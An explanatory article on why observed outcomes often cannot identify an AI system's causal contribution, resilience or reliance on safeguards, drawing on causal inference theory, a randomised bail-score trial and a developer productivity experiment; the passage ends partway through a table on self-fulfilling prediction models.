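# Why the observed results of an AI system often cannot settle its risk, resilience or causal contribution

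## What it means to identify a property from outcomes

An AI system in use leaves a record of test scores, logged decisions, later diagnoses, complaints and accidents. Hospitals, companies and regulators rely on such records when they approve a system, pay for it, restrict it or withdraw it. Statisticians and economists use the term "identification" for the problem of how much a given kind of record can establish, however long it grows. This problem comes before any calculation. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) distinguishes it, as the question of what there is to learn from data, from inference, which concerns how to learn it.

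Suppose two hospitals use different AI systems to screen chest X-rays. Each hospital has a log of 100 cases, and in each log the final result was right 94 times. The systems may still differ in several ways that matter to whoever must decide about them.

- Contribution: radiologists at the first hospital would have got 85 of the 100 cases right on their own. Radiologists at the second would have got 94, so the second system added nothing.
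- Resilience, meaning how well performance holds up when conditions change: the first system responds to shadows on the lung. The second responds to a mark that one scanner prints on images from the ward with the sickest patients, and it will fail when the hospital replaces that scanner.
- Reliance on safeguards, the people or components that catch a system's errors: the first system's own output was right 94 times. The second system's output was right 80 times, and a human reader corrected another 14 cases before anyone logged the result.

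Nobody could work out any of this from the figure of 94.

### Identifiable, partially identified, not identifiable

A property is identifiable when the full distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determines its value. The full distribution means the frequencies that unlimited data of the same kind would show. To prove that a property is not identifiable, it is enough to find one pair of systems that both satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data, but differ in the property.

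*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) defines identification formally. Let θ be a complete description of a system and its surroundings, and let P^θ be the distribution of data that this description implies. Two descriptions θ1 and θ2 are observationally equivalent if P^θ1 = P^θ2. A quantity a(θ) is identified if a(θ1) = a(θ2) whenever θ1 and θ2 are observationally equivalent. The definition applies to one quantity at a time, so the data may identify a system's accuracy without identifying its inner workings.

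More data of the same kind reduces sampling error but does not resolve non-identifiability. If a system gets 94 of 100 cases right, a standard 95 percent interval for its long-run accuracy runs from about 88 to 97 percent. With 10,000 cases and the same success rate, the uncertainty shrinks to about half a percentage point either way. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the word "identifiability" in 1949, distinguished sampling error from "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject". Ten million more rows in the X-ray log, for example, would still contain no information about what the radiologists would have done alone.

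McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of nineteenth-century doctors who blamed epidemics on bad air. They had some good evidence, since foul smells and stagnant water predicted disease and better sanitation often improved health. But germ theory was compatible with the same observations, and more observations of the same kind would not necessarily have shown which theory was right. Germ theory became compelling when new evidence separated foul surroundings from exposure to particular microbes.

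Partial identification lies between the two extremes and means that the data narrow a property to a range. If a log records the true answer for 80 of 100 cases and the system was right in 75 of those 80, its accuracy over all 100 is between 75 and 95 percent. Basse and Bojinov call this range the identification region, which contains every value compatible with the data and the assumptions.

Assumptions can shrink the range. If the hospital assumes that the system does as well on the 20 unchecked cases as on the 80 checked ones, the range narrows to a single value, 75/80, or about 94 percent. But no log of this kind could show that the assumption is false. Basse and Bojinov distinguish assumptions that some possible data would refute from assumptions that no possible data would refute, and by their definition this one is of the second kind. The 94 percent looks the same as a figure from a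 complete log, but less evidence supports it.

### Three levels of causal question

Whether a screening system improved anything is a causal question, and causal questions differ in the data needed to answer them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted them into three levels.

The lowest level is association, or what we can infer about one thing from observing another. Pearl's example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, which a shop can check in its sales records. The next level is intervention, which concerns what happens to Y if someone sets X to a chosen value. This is written P(Y | do(X)), whereas P(Y | X) describes mere observation. A hospital asks an interventional question when it wants to know how many diagnoses would be right if it ran every X-ray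 through the system. The top level is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case under a different action, given what did happen. An example is whether the radiologist would have missed this patient's tumour without the alert.

Pearl's rule is that a question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one. A record shows each case under only one condition, and somebody had a reason for choosing that condition. If the reason also affects the outcome, comparing the recorded groups mixes the effect of the action with the effect of the reason. An experiment removes the reason by assigning conditions at random, so it gives the average result under each condition. It still shows each case under only one condition, so no data set records what a single patient would have experienced under both.

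*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary population in which a quarter of the people are naturally resistant to a disease. With a certain drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with hypertension, and in this population only resistant people have hypertension.

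In the records, 74 percent of treated patients survive, against 32 percent of untreated patients, a gap of 42 points in the drug's favour. But if everyone took the drug, 25 percent would survive, and if nobody took it, 40 percent would, so its average effect is a loss of 15 points. The table also implies that 44 percent survive under the doctors' actual prescribing, about 4 points more than with no drug at all. The 42-point gap therefore measures neither the small benefit of the drug as doctors use it nor the great harm of giving it to everyone.

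Only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, and about 89 percent of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. No experiment produces these counterfactual figures directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate them only because they wrote down the whole mechanism themselves.

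A second construction by Bareinboim and colleagues shows that even a careful analyst cannot detect the problem from the records alone, no matter how many there are. It describes two worlds in which patients either take a treatment or do not, and either recover or do not. In both worlds, each of the four possible combinations makes up a quarter of the records. But the treatment has no effect in the first world, while in the second it would cure one group of patients, none of whom ever take it.

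| What the record contains | Share of records | Recovers if treated, first world | Recovers if treated, second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 1/4 | yes | yes |
| Treated, did not recover | 1/4 | no | no |
| Untreated, recovered | 1/4 | yes | yes |
| Untreated, did not recover | 1/4 | no | yes |

If everyone took the treatment, half would recover in the first world and three quarters in the second. The two worlds are observationally equivalent given only the records, so the treatment's effect is not identifiable from them. The same is true if "treated" means that a doctor consulted an AI system and "recovered" means that the diagnosis was right. A randomised trial would distinguish the two worlds, because the treated group's recovery rate would be 1/2 in the first and 3/4 in the second.

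A randomized trial can fail to distinguish a treatment that does nothing from one that helps some patients and harms others. Ibeling and Icard (2021) give an example with two fair coins in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. The first coin decides whether a patient receives the treatment. The second decides whether the patient recovers only with the treatment or only without it. The treatment therefore helps half of the patients and harms the other half. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. Every possible experiment on treatment and recovery would give the same results if the treatment did nothing and patients had a 50 percent natural recovery rate.

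The trial does show that the treatment rescues between 0 and 1/2 of patients. This range follows from the bounds that Basse and Bojinov derive for a joint distribution when only its two separate distributions are known. The two worlds are at opposite ends of the range. Adding more patients to the trial would not show which world is the real one, but the same trial would have shown it if the hospital had also recorded a feature that distinguishes the two kinds of patient.

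Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these examples are typical. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem covers all causal models over a given set of variables. It shows that the models in which lower-level data fix every higher-level answer form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions, while the step from experiments to counterfactuals has a few, such as when the outcome always copies the action. Ibeling and Icard added that data cannot verify, even in principle, any assumption strong enough to justify that second step in general. Fokoué (2026) applies the levels to AI in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* and points out that the barrier does not depend on the volume of data or the capacity of the model.

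Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that the theorem is not a general impossibility result. Much of causal inference consists of working out when lower-level data, combined with modest assumptions about the mechanism, do answer a higher-level question. The theorem also concerns only exact answers, and data that don't give an exact answer may still narrow it to a tiny range. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, 99 percent of patients recover with a treatment and 1 percent recover without it. By the same bounds, the treatment made the difference for between 98 and 99 percent of patients. That share is not strictly identified, but it is known closely enough for any practical purpose. The width of the range has to be worked out case by case.

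### Two hospitals with one model

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, June 2026), a paper on how organisations should govern AI, argues that the properties that matter most for governance are typically not identifiable from outcomes alone. According to the paper, two systems with identical observed performance may differ substantially in causal contribution, and two with identical risk profiles may differ in resilience under distribution shift, when a system meets inputs or conditions unlike those of its training and testing. The paper states the claim formally as Proposition 3.1.

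Let Conf(D | E) be a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much confidence the available evidence E warrants in a decision D, such as deploying a model. An organisation should act when Conf(D | E) exceeds a threshold τ(D), which it sets in advance and makes higher when more is at stake. Proposition 3.1 holds that two systems with indistinguishable observed outcomes may still require different decisions, because the warranted confidence may differ between them.

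In the paper's example, two hospitals deploy the same diagnostic model, and each finds it 94 percent accurate on its own patients. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs every time a clinician overrides it, monitors for drift and keeps an audit trail. At Hospital B, clinicians use the model where they find it helpful, there is no comparison group, and nobody records overrides systematically. Only Hospital A can defend a confident decision to deploy the model.

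That seems right, but the model is the same at both hospitals, along with any hidden weakness it has, and the example varies only the evidence. Demonstrating non-identifiability requires two systems that have the same outcomes but differ in some property. Neither the example nor the proposition provides such a pair. The proposition follows directly from making confidence depend on E, and it would still be true if accuracy revealed everything worth knowing about a model, because one hospital might still keep better files than the other.

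The word "outcomes" raises a second difficulty. The two hospitals match only in the headline figure. Hospital A also has the results of a randomised rollout and a log of overrides, which Hospital B lacks, and these too are records of what the system did and what followed. Srivastava and Sah write that collecting more outcome data does not close the gap between the hospitals. That is true if Hospital B only adds rows to the log it already keeps, but not if it gathers outcomes under a better design.

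Two claims need separate names. The hidden-property claim is that two systems can produce the same distribution of outcomes but differ in contribution, resilience or closeness to harm. The justification claim is that the same system can deserve more or less confidence depending on the evidence about it. Srivastava and Sah assert the hidden-property claim in prose, but their proposition and example support the justification claim. Both claims are true. The justification claim is close to a truism, but the hidden-property claim needs a demonstration for each property and each kind of data. The two worlds with identical treatment records are one such demonstration.

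Whether a property is identifiable and whether the evidence justifies a claim about it are separate questions in practice too. Accuracy is identifiable from a log of ten cases with every true answer filled in, but such a log gives weak justification for a statement about accuracy, and a longer one is needed. A hospital might hold ten million X-ray results with a flawless audit trail but no information about how its radiologists perform unaided. The system's contribution would then remain unidentified until someone made a new kind of observation or defended a new assumption. The paper's wider framework, including six properties it requires of good evidence, is conceptual, and Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it against the results of real governance decisions.

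### What outcomes can identify

Srivastava and Sah remark that performance is identifiable from outcomes. This is true of accuracy, the share of cases in which the system's answer matches the true one, if the log records both answers for every case. Basse and Bojinov give a simple sufficient condition: a property is identifiable if it is a function of the distribution of the observed data. Accuracy meets this condition because anyone can calculate it from such a log without assuming anything about how the system works.

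By the same reasoning, a complete log identifies more than accuracy. It shows how often the system misses disease and how often it raises a false alarm, both overall and within every group of patients that the log distinguishes. It also shows whether nine in ten of the patients given a 90 percent risk turned out to be ill. If two systems read the same X-rays, the log identifies the difference between their error rates. For many purchasing decisions, this is most of what a buyer wants to know.

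The first condition is that the true answer is recorded for every case. If the hospital follows up only the patients whom the system flagged, the rate of missed disease can no longer be identified. The second is that the results are applied only to the tested population. A log from one city's hospitals identifies accuracy for patients like those in the log, examined with the same equipment. Extending the figure to another city requires an assumption from outside the log.

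Outcome data can identify more properties when their collection is designed for that purpose. If a hospital randomly assigns X-rays to be read with or without the system, the difference in observed outcome frequency between the two groups identifies the system's average contribution.

Some properties can be proved in only one direction. For example, one verified case in the log proves that a screening system can dismiss a plainly visible tumour. If the log contains no such case, systems that would dismiss one and systems that would not may both be compatible with everything the hospital has seen. Basse and Bojinov allow for this by defining identifiability at a particular observed result, so a property can be identifiable from one set of data but not from another.

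## How much of an observed result the AI caused

The causal contribution of an AI system is the outcome with the AI minus the outcome that the same cases would have had without it. A hospital that uses a screening system can see from its log how many diagnoses are right, but not how many are right because of the system.

Statisticians define the AI's effect on a case using potential outcomes, a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. For each case i, Y_i(1) is the outcome if staff use the AI, and Y_i(0) is the outcome if they do not. Each outcome equals 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. The effect is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), which is 1 if using the AI changes the diagnosis from wrong to right, −1 if it changes it from right to wrong, and 0 if it makes no difference to whether the diagnosis is right. Since the log never contains both outcomes for the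 same case, an analyst who wants an average effect needs other cases whose outcomes can substitute for the missing ones.

### Effect and selection

The obvious stand-ins are the cases where staff left the AI off. Adding and subtracting the same term, E[Y(0) | used], splits the gap between the two groups into two parts:

E[Y | used] − E[Y | not used] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | used] + (E[Y(0) | used] − E[Y(0) | not used])

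E means an average. The first term on the right is the average effect of the AI on the cases where staff used it. The bracketed term is selection, the difference there would have been between the two groups even if nobody had used the AI.

Suppose staff diagnose 98 percent of easy cases and 78 percent of hard cases correctly, whether or not they use the AI. They prefer to use it on easy cases.

| | AI used | AI not used |
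|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 784 right of 800 (98%) | 196 right of 200 (98%) |
| Hard cases | 156 right of 200 (78%) | 624 right of 800 (78%) |
| All cases | 940 right of 1,000 (94%) | 820 right of 1,000 (82%) |

The AI's effect is zero, and the 12 points it appears to add in the bottom row come entirely from selection. Difficulty is a confounder, a factor that affects both whether staff use the AI and how the case turns out.

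Selection can also hide a benefit. Suppose staff instead use the AI on 200 easy and 800 hard cases, and it raises accuracy on the hard ones from 78 to 88 percent. Logged accuracy is then 90 percent with the AI and 94 percent without it. A manager who reads only those two figures might cancel a system that produced 80 more correct diagnoses.

If the log records difficulty, an analyst can compare cases of similar difficulty, which removes the false gap in the table. This works only if nothing else about a case influences both the choice to use the AI and the result. This assumption, called unconfoundedness, is another that the analyst cannot refute from the log, and it is often doubtful. For example, a radiologist may leave the AI off because a patient looks unwell, and the log does not record how the patient looked.

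Without any such assumption, the record gives only a wide range for the AI's effect. If staff had used the AI on all 2,000 cases in the table, between 940 and 1,940 diagnoses would have been right, since nobody knows how the 1,000 unassisted cases would have gone with it. If they had never used it, between 820 and 1,820 would have been right. The average effect is therefore between −44 and +56 percentage points. For outcomes that are simply right or wrong, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the record alone can't establish whether the AI helps or harms.

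### When a decision hides the outcome

The X-ray log contains the true diagnosis for every case, but in many settings the decision itself determines whether anyone learns the truth. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. If the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

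A randomised trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how far good design can help isolate an AI system's effect. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge there chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is calculated from the person's age and criminal history. It rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a fixed formula converts these ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the trial randomly assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Every case had a score, and the assignment determined whether the judge saw it.

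*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. The judge decided 943 of these cases without the score and 948 with it.

| Judge's decision | Formula recommended signature bond | Formula recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without the score: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Without the score: cash bail | 89 | 149 |
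| With the score: signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| With the score: cash bail | 70 | 173 |

The judge can make two kinds of error. A failed release is when the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then commits an offence. Needless bail is when the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The court can count only the failed releases. Without the score, the judge set cash bail for 238 people, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on a signature bond. Some of them paid and went free, but having their own money at stake may have changed how they behaved.

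The judge's error rate is therefore not identifiable in either group, but the difference between the two rates is. A person counts as safe if he or she would commit no offence on a signature bond. Every safe person either gets a signature bond, which the court can observe, or gets needless bail, which it can't. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, the share of safe people is the same in both groups apart from random variation. So if the score leads the judge to give more safe people signature bonds, needless bail must fall by the same amount.

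In symbols, let FP be the share of cases with needless bail, FN the share with failed releases and TN the share of safe people released. The subscript 1 means with the score and 0 means without it. Since FP₁ + TN₁ = FP₀ + TN₀, it follows that

FP₁ − FP₀ = TN₀ − TN₁

and the change in total error is (FN₁ − FN₀) + (TN₀ − TN₁), which contains only things the court can count.

Invented round numbers make this easier to see. Take 1,000 cases in each group.

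| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no offence | 600 | 620 |
| Released, offence | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |
| Total errors if 700 people are safe | 250 | 210 |
| Total errors if 800 people are safe | 350 | 310 |

If 700 people are safe, the judge alone makes 150 failed releases and 100 needless bail decisions. If 800 are safe, needless bail decisions rise to 200. The data can't show which number of safe people is correct, if either, but the score prevents 40 errors in both cases.

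Needless bail and failed releases may not be equally bad, so the method allows for weights. If needless bail costs ℓ times as much as a failed release, D'Amour's rearrangement of the result comes to

change in cost = (1 + ℓ) × change in failed releases − ℓ × change in the release rate

with both changes measured as shares of all cases. D'Amour points out that analysts already track both of these quantities. The formula adds a principled way to trade one against the other. In Dane County the release rate hardly moved. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, or 74.8 percent of cases without the score and 74.4 percent with it. Any improvement would have had to come almost entirely from choosing better whom to release.

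The argument needs three assumptions. First, who gets a score must be random, which the design guarantees. Second, the score must affect the arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption fails if the judge tells the person about a high score and the warning changes their behaviour. Third, one case must not influence another, so Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests.

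The method also defines error narrowly, judging each decision only by what the person would have done on a signature bond. If someone would have offended with or without bail, setting bail counts as correct even though it did not prevent the offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and note that accounting for both potential outcomes, with and without bail, generally requires stronger assumptions. The same problem prevents a randomised trial from showing how many individual patients a drug rescued.

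### What the trial shows about the score

The score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate, and the estimates were fairly precise. One likely reason is that the judge's decisions changed little. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. A score can contribute only by changing decisions, so even a very accurate one would contribute nothing if the judge ignored it. A mediocre score might still help a judge who knew when to rely on it.

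The trial had no group in which the formula replaced the judge, so it did not directly test whether the court would have done better that way. But anyone can calculate the formula's recommendation for every case and compare it with the judge's decision. Cases in which the two agreed do not affect the comparison. When the formula recommended bail and the judge released the person, the court knows what happened next. The comparison is unresolved only for cases in which the judge set bail and the formula recommended release, which made up 89 of the 943 cases without the score, or 9.4 percent.

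For each of these 89 people, the formula was right and the judge wrong if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond, and the reverse if they would have offended. Each open case can therefore shift the gap between the two error counts by two. With equal weights and data from this group alone, the difference in error rates can be narrowed only to a range about 19 percentage points wide. In the group that saw the score, 70 of 948 cases were open, so the range is about 15 points wide.

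Combining the groups can narrow the range further. For people whom the formula would have released, the analyst takes the larger of the two groups' observed shares of offenders, and does the same for non-offenders. Nobody is both an offender and a non-offender, so these shares do not overlap, and only the remainder is unknown. Adding up everyone released in either group would be a mistake, because the data do not show how many people the judge would have released both with and without the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that no method can give a narrower range without further assumptions.

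These bounds showed that the formula alone would have produced substantially more needless bail than the judge did, while the difference in failed releases was generally not significant. With new crime as the outcome, the judge was preferable if needless bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a failed release. Below that weight, the data did not show which was better, and they did not show the formula to be preferable at any weight between 0.01 and 100. For new violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35 in the earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024).

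The same method can evaluate a system that did not exist when the trial took place, if someone can run it on the old files. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the inputs of the risk score and asked it for a yes or no on bail. It too was harsher than the judge. That result comes from one ageing model and one prompt, but a court could repeat the test with a current model without putting any defendant at risk.

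Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from about 40 percent of the enrolled cases and present the results as an illustration of the method. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, which ran the trial, published its own evaluation, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). A result from Dane County also would not settle how much the score contributes elsewhere. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial of the same risk score in four Utah counties, where judges decide from paper files alone and at the same time rule on whether the arrest had probable cause. The score could be equally accurate in both places and still make a different contribution to the results.

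### Output and speed in software development

Programmers were among the first professionals to use AI for much of their daily work, and software companies publish many figures about it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, collects several. Google's chief executive reported in 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. Each week, the payments company Stripe accepts over 1,300 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in which AI agents wrote all the code.

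These figures measure how much of the code AI typed, not how much software the company would have produced without it. The same share of AI-written code can go with a faster or a slower developer. Suppose that writing code takes up 30 percent of a developer's time and that AI writes 75 percent of the code, saving three quarters of that time. If nothing else changes, the total time per project falls by 22.5 percent, so the developer works about 1.3 times as fast. If checking and correcting the generated code adds back 10 percent of the original total time, the developer works only about 1.14 times as fast. If it adds back 25 percent, the developer is slower than before.

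A company's total output is not enough to determine how much AI sped up its developers. If a company ships twice as much software as a year ago and employs 50 percent more developers, each developer ships a third more. AI may account for part of that increase, but so may faster computers, greater experience or easier projects. The acceleration attributable to AI is the developers' actual output divided by what the same developers would have produced in the same period without AI, a figure that no company report contains.

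*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

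| Effect of allowing AI on completion time | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the study | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes took about 119 with AI allowed, and the developers believed it had taken about 80. They were experts who had just done the work, but they still had to guess how long it would have taken without AI. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which staff report large gains. The review *Vibe Coding* cites an internal study by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that found both a large self-assessed gain and a rise in merged pull requests per engineer. *Vibe Coding* notes that such figures describe the volume of output, not productivity in the strict sense.

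The 19 percent is an average for 16 people, on code they knew very well, with tools that are now more than a year and a half old, so it is little evidence of how current models affect productivity. It is also the effect of being allowed to use AI, since developers could choose not to use it. Other studies have found gains. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which programmers finished their tasks substantially faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and field studies in which improvements depended strongly on context. These results need not conflict with METR's, because the effect depends on the combination of tool, user and task. An assistant that helps a newcomer to a codebase may hinder the person who wrote it.

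*AI-driven Software Development* rejects the amount of generated code as a measure of success and recommends others, such as the time from request to release and the number of defects. These are better measures, but on their own they still don't show how much of a change the AI caused. If defects fall after a company adopts AI, they might also have fallen without it.

*Vibe Coding* reports that in February 2026 METR flagged selection effects in its follow-up result for newly recruited developers and called that result "very weak evidence". Selection can affect even a randomised trial, because people decide what to submit to it. For example, a developer might have ten tasks, and AI would halve the time she needs for five of them and make no difference to the other five. If she keeps the first five out of the study because she doesn't want to risk doing them by hand, the trial will randomise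 only the other five and correctly find no effect on them. It will miss her large gain on the tasks she withheld. The more people depend on AI, the harder it becomes to recruit them for work without it.

### Randomised rollout and difference-in-differences

Most organisations don't introduce a system everywhere on the same day. If they choose at random which sites get it first, the sites still waiting become a comparison group at little extra cost. This randomised rollout removes selection because the order doesn't depend on how well a site would have done anyway. It identifies the average effect for the sites and period it covers, provided that the organisation records outcomes in the same way everywhere and the AI at one site doesn't affect the others. With only a few sites, the groups can still differ substantially by chance.

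Comparing a team that has AI with one that doesn't assumes that the first team's AI doesn't affect the second team's results, which is often false in office work. Suppose that two teams each complete ten changes a week and share the same reviewers. One team gets AI and submits more code, which leaves the reviewers less time for the other team's work. The team with AI now completes twelve changes a week and the other completes eight. The comparison shows a gain of four changes a week, but the company's total is still twenty. The comparison can also understate the benefit, for example if the team with AI writes tools that help the other team improve too.

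A common way to limit spillover is to randomise larger units, so that either everyone who shares reviewers gets the AI or no one does. This leaves fewer units, which makes the estimate less precise. The Utah bail trial dealt with one kind of spillover by randomising defendants instead of individual decisions. If the judge received the score after a defendant's first arrest, judges also received it after each of that defendant's later arrests. An earlier decision made with the score therefore could not affect a later one about the same person made without it. This did not prevent spillover through the judges, who still saw some files with the score and some without.

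Often an AI system is already in use and nobody randomised its introduction. Srivastava and Sah list difference-in-differences among the methods that can then support a decision to keep paying for the system. The method compares the change at a site that adopted the AI with the change over the same period at a site that did not. If the share of correct diagnoses rose from 85 to 94 percent at a hospital that adopted the AI and from 86 to 91 percent at one that did not, the method would attribute 4 of the first hospital's 9 percentage points of improvement to the AI.

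(94 − 85) − (91 − 86) = 4 points

The hospital using the AI improved by nine points, and the second hospital improved by five without it, perhaps because new scanners arrived across the region. The estimated effect of the AI is therefore four points, rather than the nine that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

Unlike a comparison at a single moment, subtracting each hospital's starting level removes any fixed difference between the two, including differences that nobody measured. But the method assumes parallel trends, which here means that the first hospital would also have improved by five points without the AI. No data can confirm this, because the first hospital did adopt the AI. The assumption is more credible if the two hospitals' results changed by similar amounts for several years beforehand, but something else may still have changed at the time of adoption.

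Adoption of an AI system often coincides with other changes. A hospital may buy a screening system after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better anyway. Or it may hire a new head of radiology who brings in the AI and also reorganises the night shift. Difference-in-differences would count the improvement from either cause as an effect of the AI. The estimate can also depend on the scale used, because if two sites start at different levels, trends that are parallel in percentage points are not parallel in proportional terms.

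Other studies rely on variation that was already close to random. Some compare cases just above and just below the score that triggers a recommendation, assuming that cases so close together are otherwise alike. Others use the fact that courts often assign cases to judges almost at random. If one judge releases more people than another, the lenient judge's cases show outcomes that the strict judge's decisions would have hidden. Both designs measure something narrower than a trial does. A comparison at the cut-off measures the effect for borderline cases, and the effect for obvious cases may be quite different.

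### Users who change with practice

A drug does not usually change how a doctor treats the next patient. An AI assistant may well do so, because the doctor learns when to trust it, grows tired of its alerts or gets out of practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They define four effects for a decision made at time t:

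- The global effect compares people who have had the AI on every decision so far with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect compares people who receive it for the first time at t with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had it all along with people who receive it for the first time at t.
- The skilling effect compares people who had it until t and have just lost it with people who never had it.

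The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In an invented example, radiologists who never use the AI get 80 percent of cases right. On first use they get 84 percent, so the immediate effect is +4 points. After long use they check the AI's output less carefully and fall back to 80 percent, so the habituation effect is −4 points and the global effect is zero. If the AI then breaks down, they get only 70 percent because they have lost practice, so the skilling effect is −10 points.

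Suppose a hospital runs a trial that randomly decides for each X-ray whether the radiologist sees the AI's output. Every radiologist uses the AI about half the time, so each has lost some care and some skill. If they are midway between radiologists who never use the AI and those who always do, they get 82 percent right with it and 75 percent without it, so the trial shows a gain of seven points. Yet giving the AI to everyone for every case would yield no gain over never having bought it. The randomisation worked, but using the AI had already changed the radiologists who read X-rays without it.

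Wang and Baiocchi show that trials which randomise individual decisions give biased answers when users grow over-reliant on the system, grow tired of its alerts, or gradually learn when to trust it. The Dane County trial randomised individual cases and METR's trial randomised individual tasks, so both could have this bias. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data tested whether one case affected the next and found no effect, though the test may have been too weak to detect one. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, simulated judges who respond to the Dane County scores in different ways, to see how those responses distort the estimated average effect on decisions.

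Randomising people instead of decisions solves part of the problem. If some radiologists always have the AI and others never do, comparing them gives the global effect directly. But if that effect is zero, the comparison cannot show whether the AI was useless from the start or an early benefit wore off, and a hospital would respond differently to each. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose a design in which some participants always have the AI, some never have it, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. Researchers can then compare people who have just started with those who never had it, and use people who have just stopped to see what happens when the AI is gone. The estimates are free of the bias but less precise for the same number of participants. The framework also assumes that the algorithm stays fixed throughout the trial, which is hard to guarantee for a commercial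 model that its developer updates every few months.

Human learning can also reverse the ranking of two systems. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant chooses which of three medical tests a doctor should use to predict a disease. The doctor greatly overrates the most informative test, weighs the second correctly and slightly overrates the third. She learns a test's true weight after using it once.

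| Average squared error of the doctor's prediction | First patient | Each later patient | Total after two | Total after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant selects all three tests | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |
| Assistant selects only the second and third tests | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.2725 |

With no tests, her error would be 0.14. On the first patient, the assistant that selects all three tests is worse than no assistant, because it gives the doctor information that she misreads. By the third patient, it does better than the cautious assistant, which never gives her a chance to learn the most informative test. A trial that ended after two patients would favour the wrong system for any hospital that planned to keep using an assistant. The doctor in this model learns far faster than a real one, so the reversal could take months, and a trial would have to last at least that long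 to detect it.

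## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Hospitals usually test a predictive model by comparing its predictions with what later happened to patients. This works well for weather forecasts, because a forecast does not affect the rain. But when doctors use a prediction to choose a treatment, the treatment can change the outcome that the hospital later uses to check the prediction. A model used this way can harm patients while its measured performance improves, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

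They measure performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A positive case is one in which the predicted event happened. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the model ranks every positive case above every negative one.

### A harmful policy with a rising AUC

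In the paper's hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It uses its old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre decides to treat only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have longer to live. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it helps.

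Some invented figures show what happens to the AUC. Half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 50 percent of them survive with radiotherapy and 30 percent without it. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 60 percent of them survive with or without radiotherapy.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing: survived / died | 250 / 250 | 150 / 350 |
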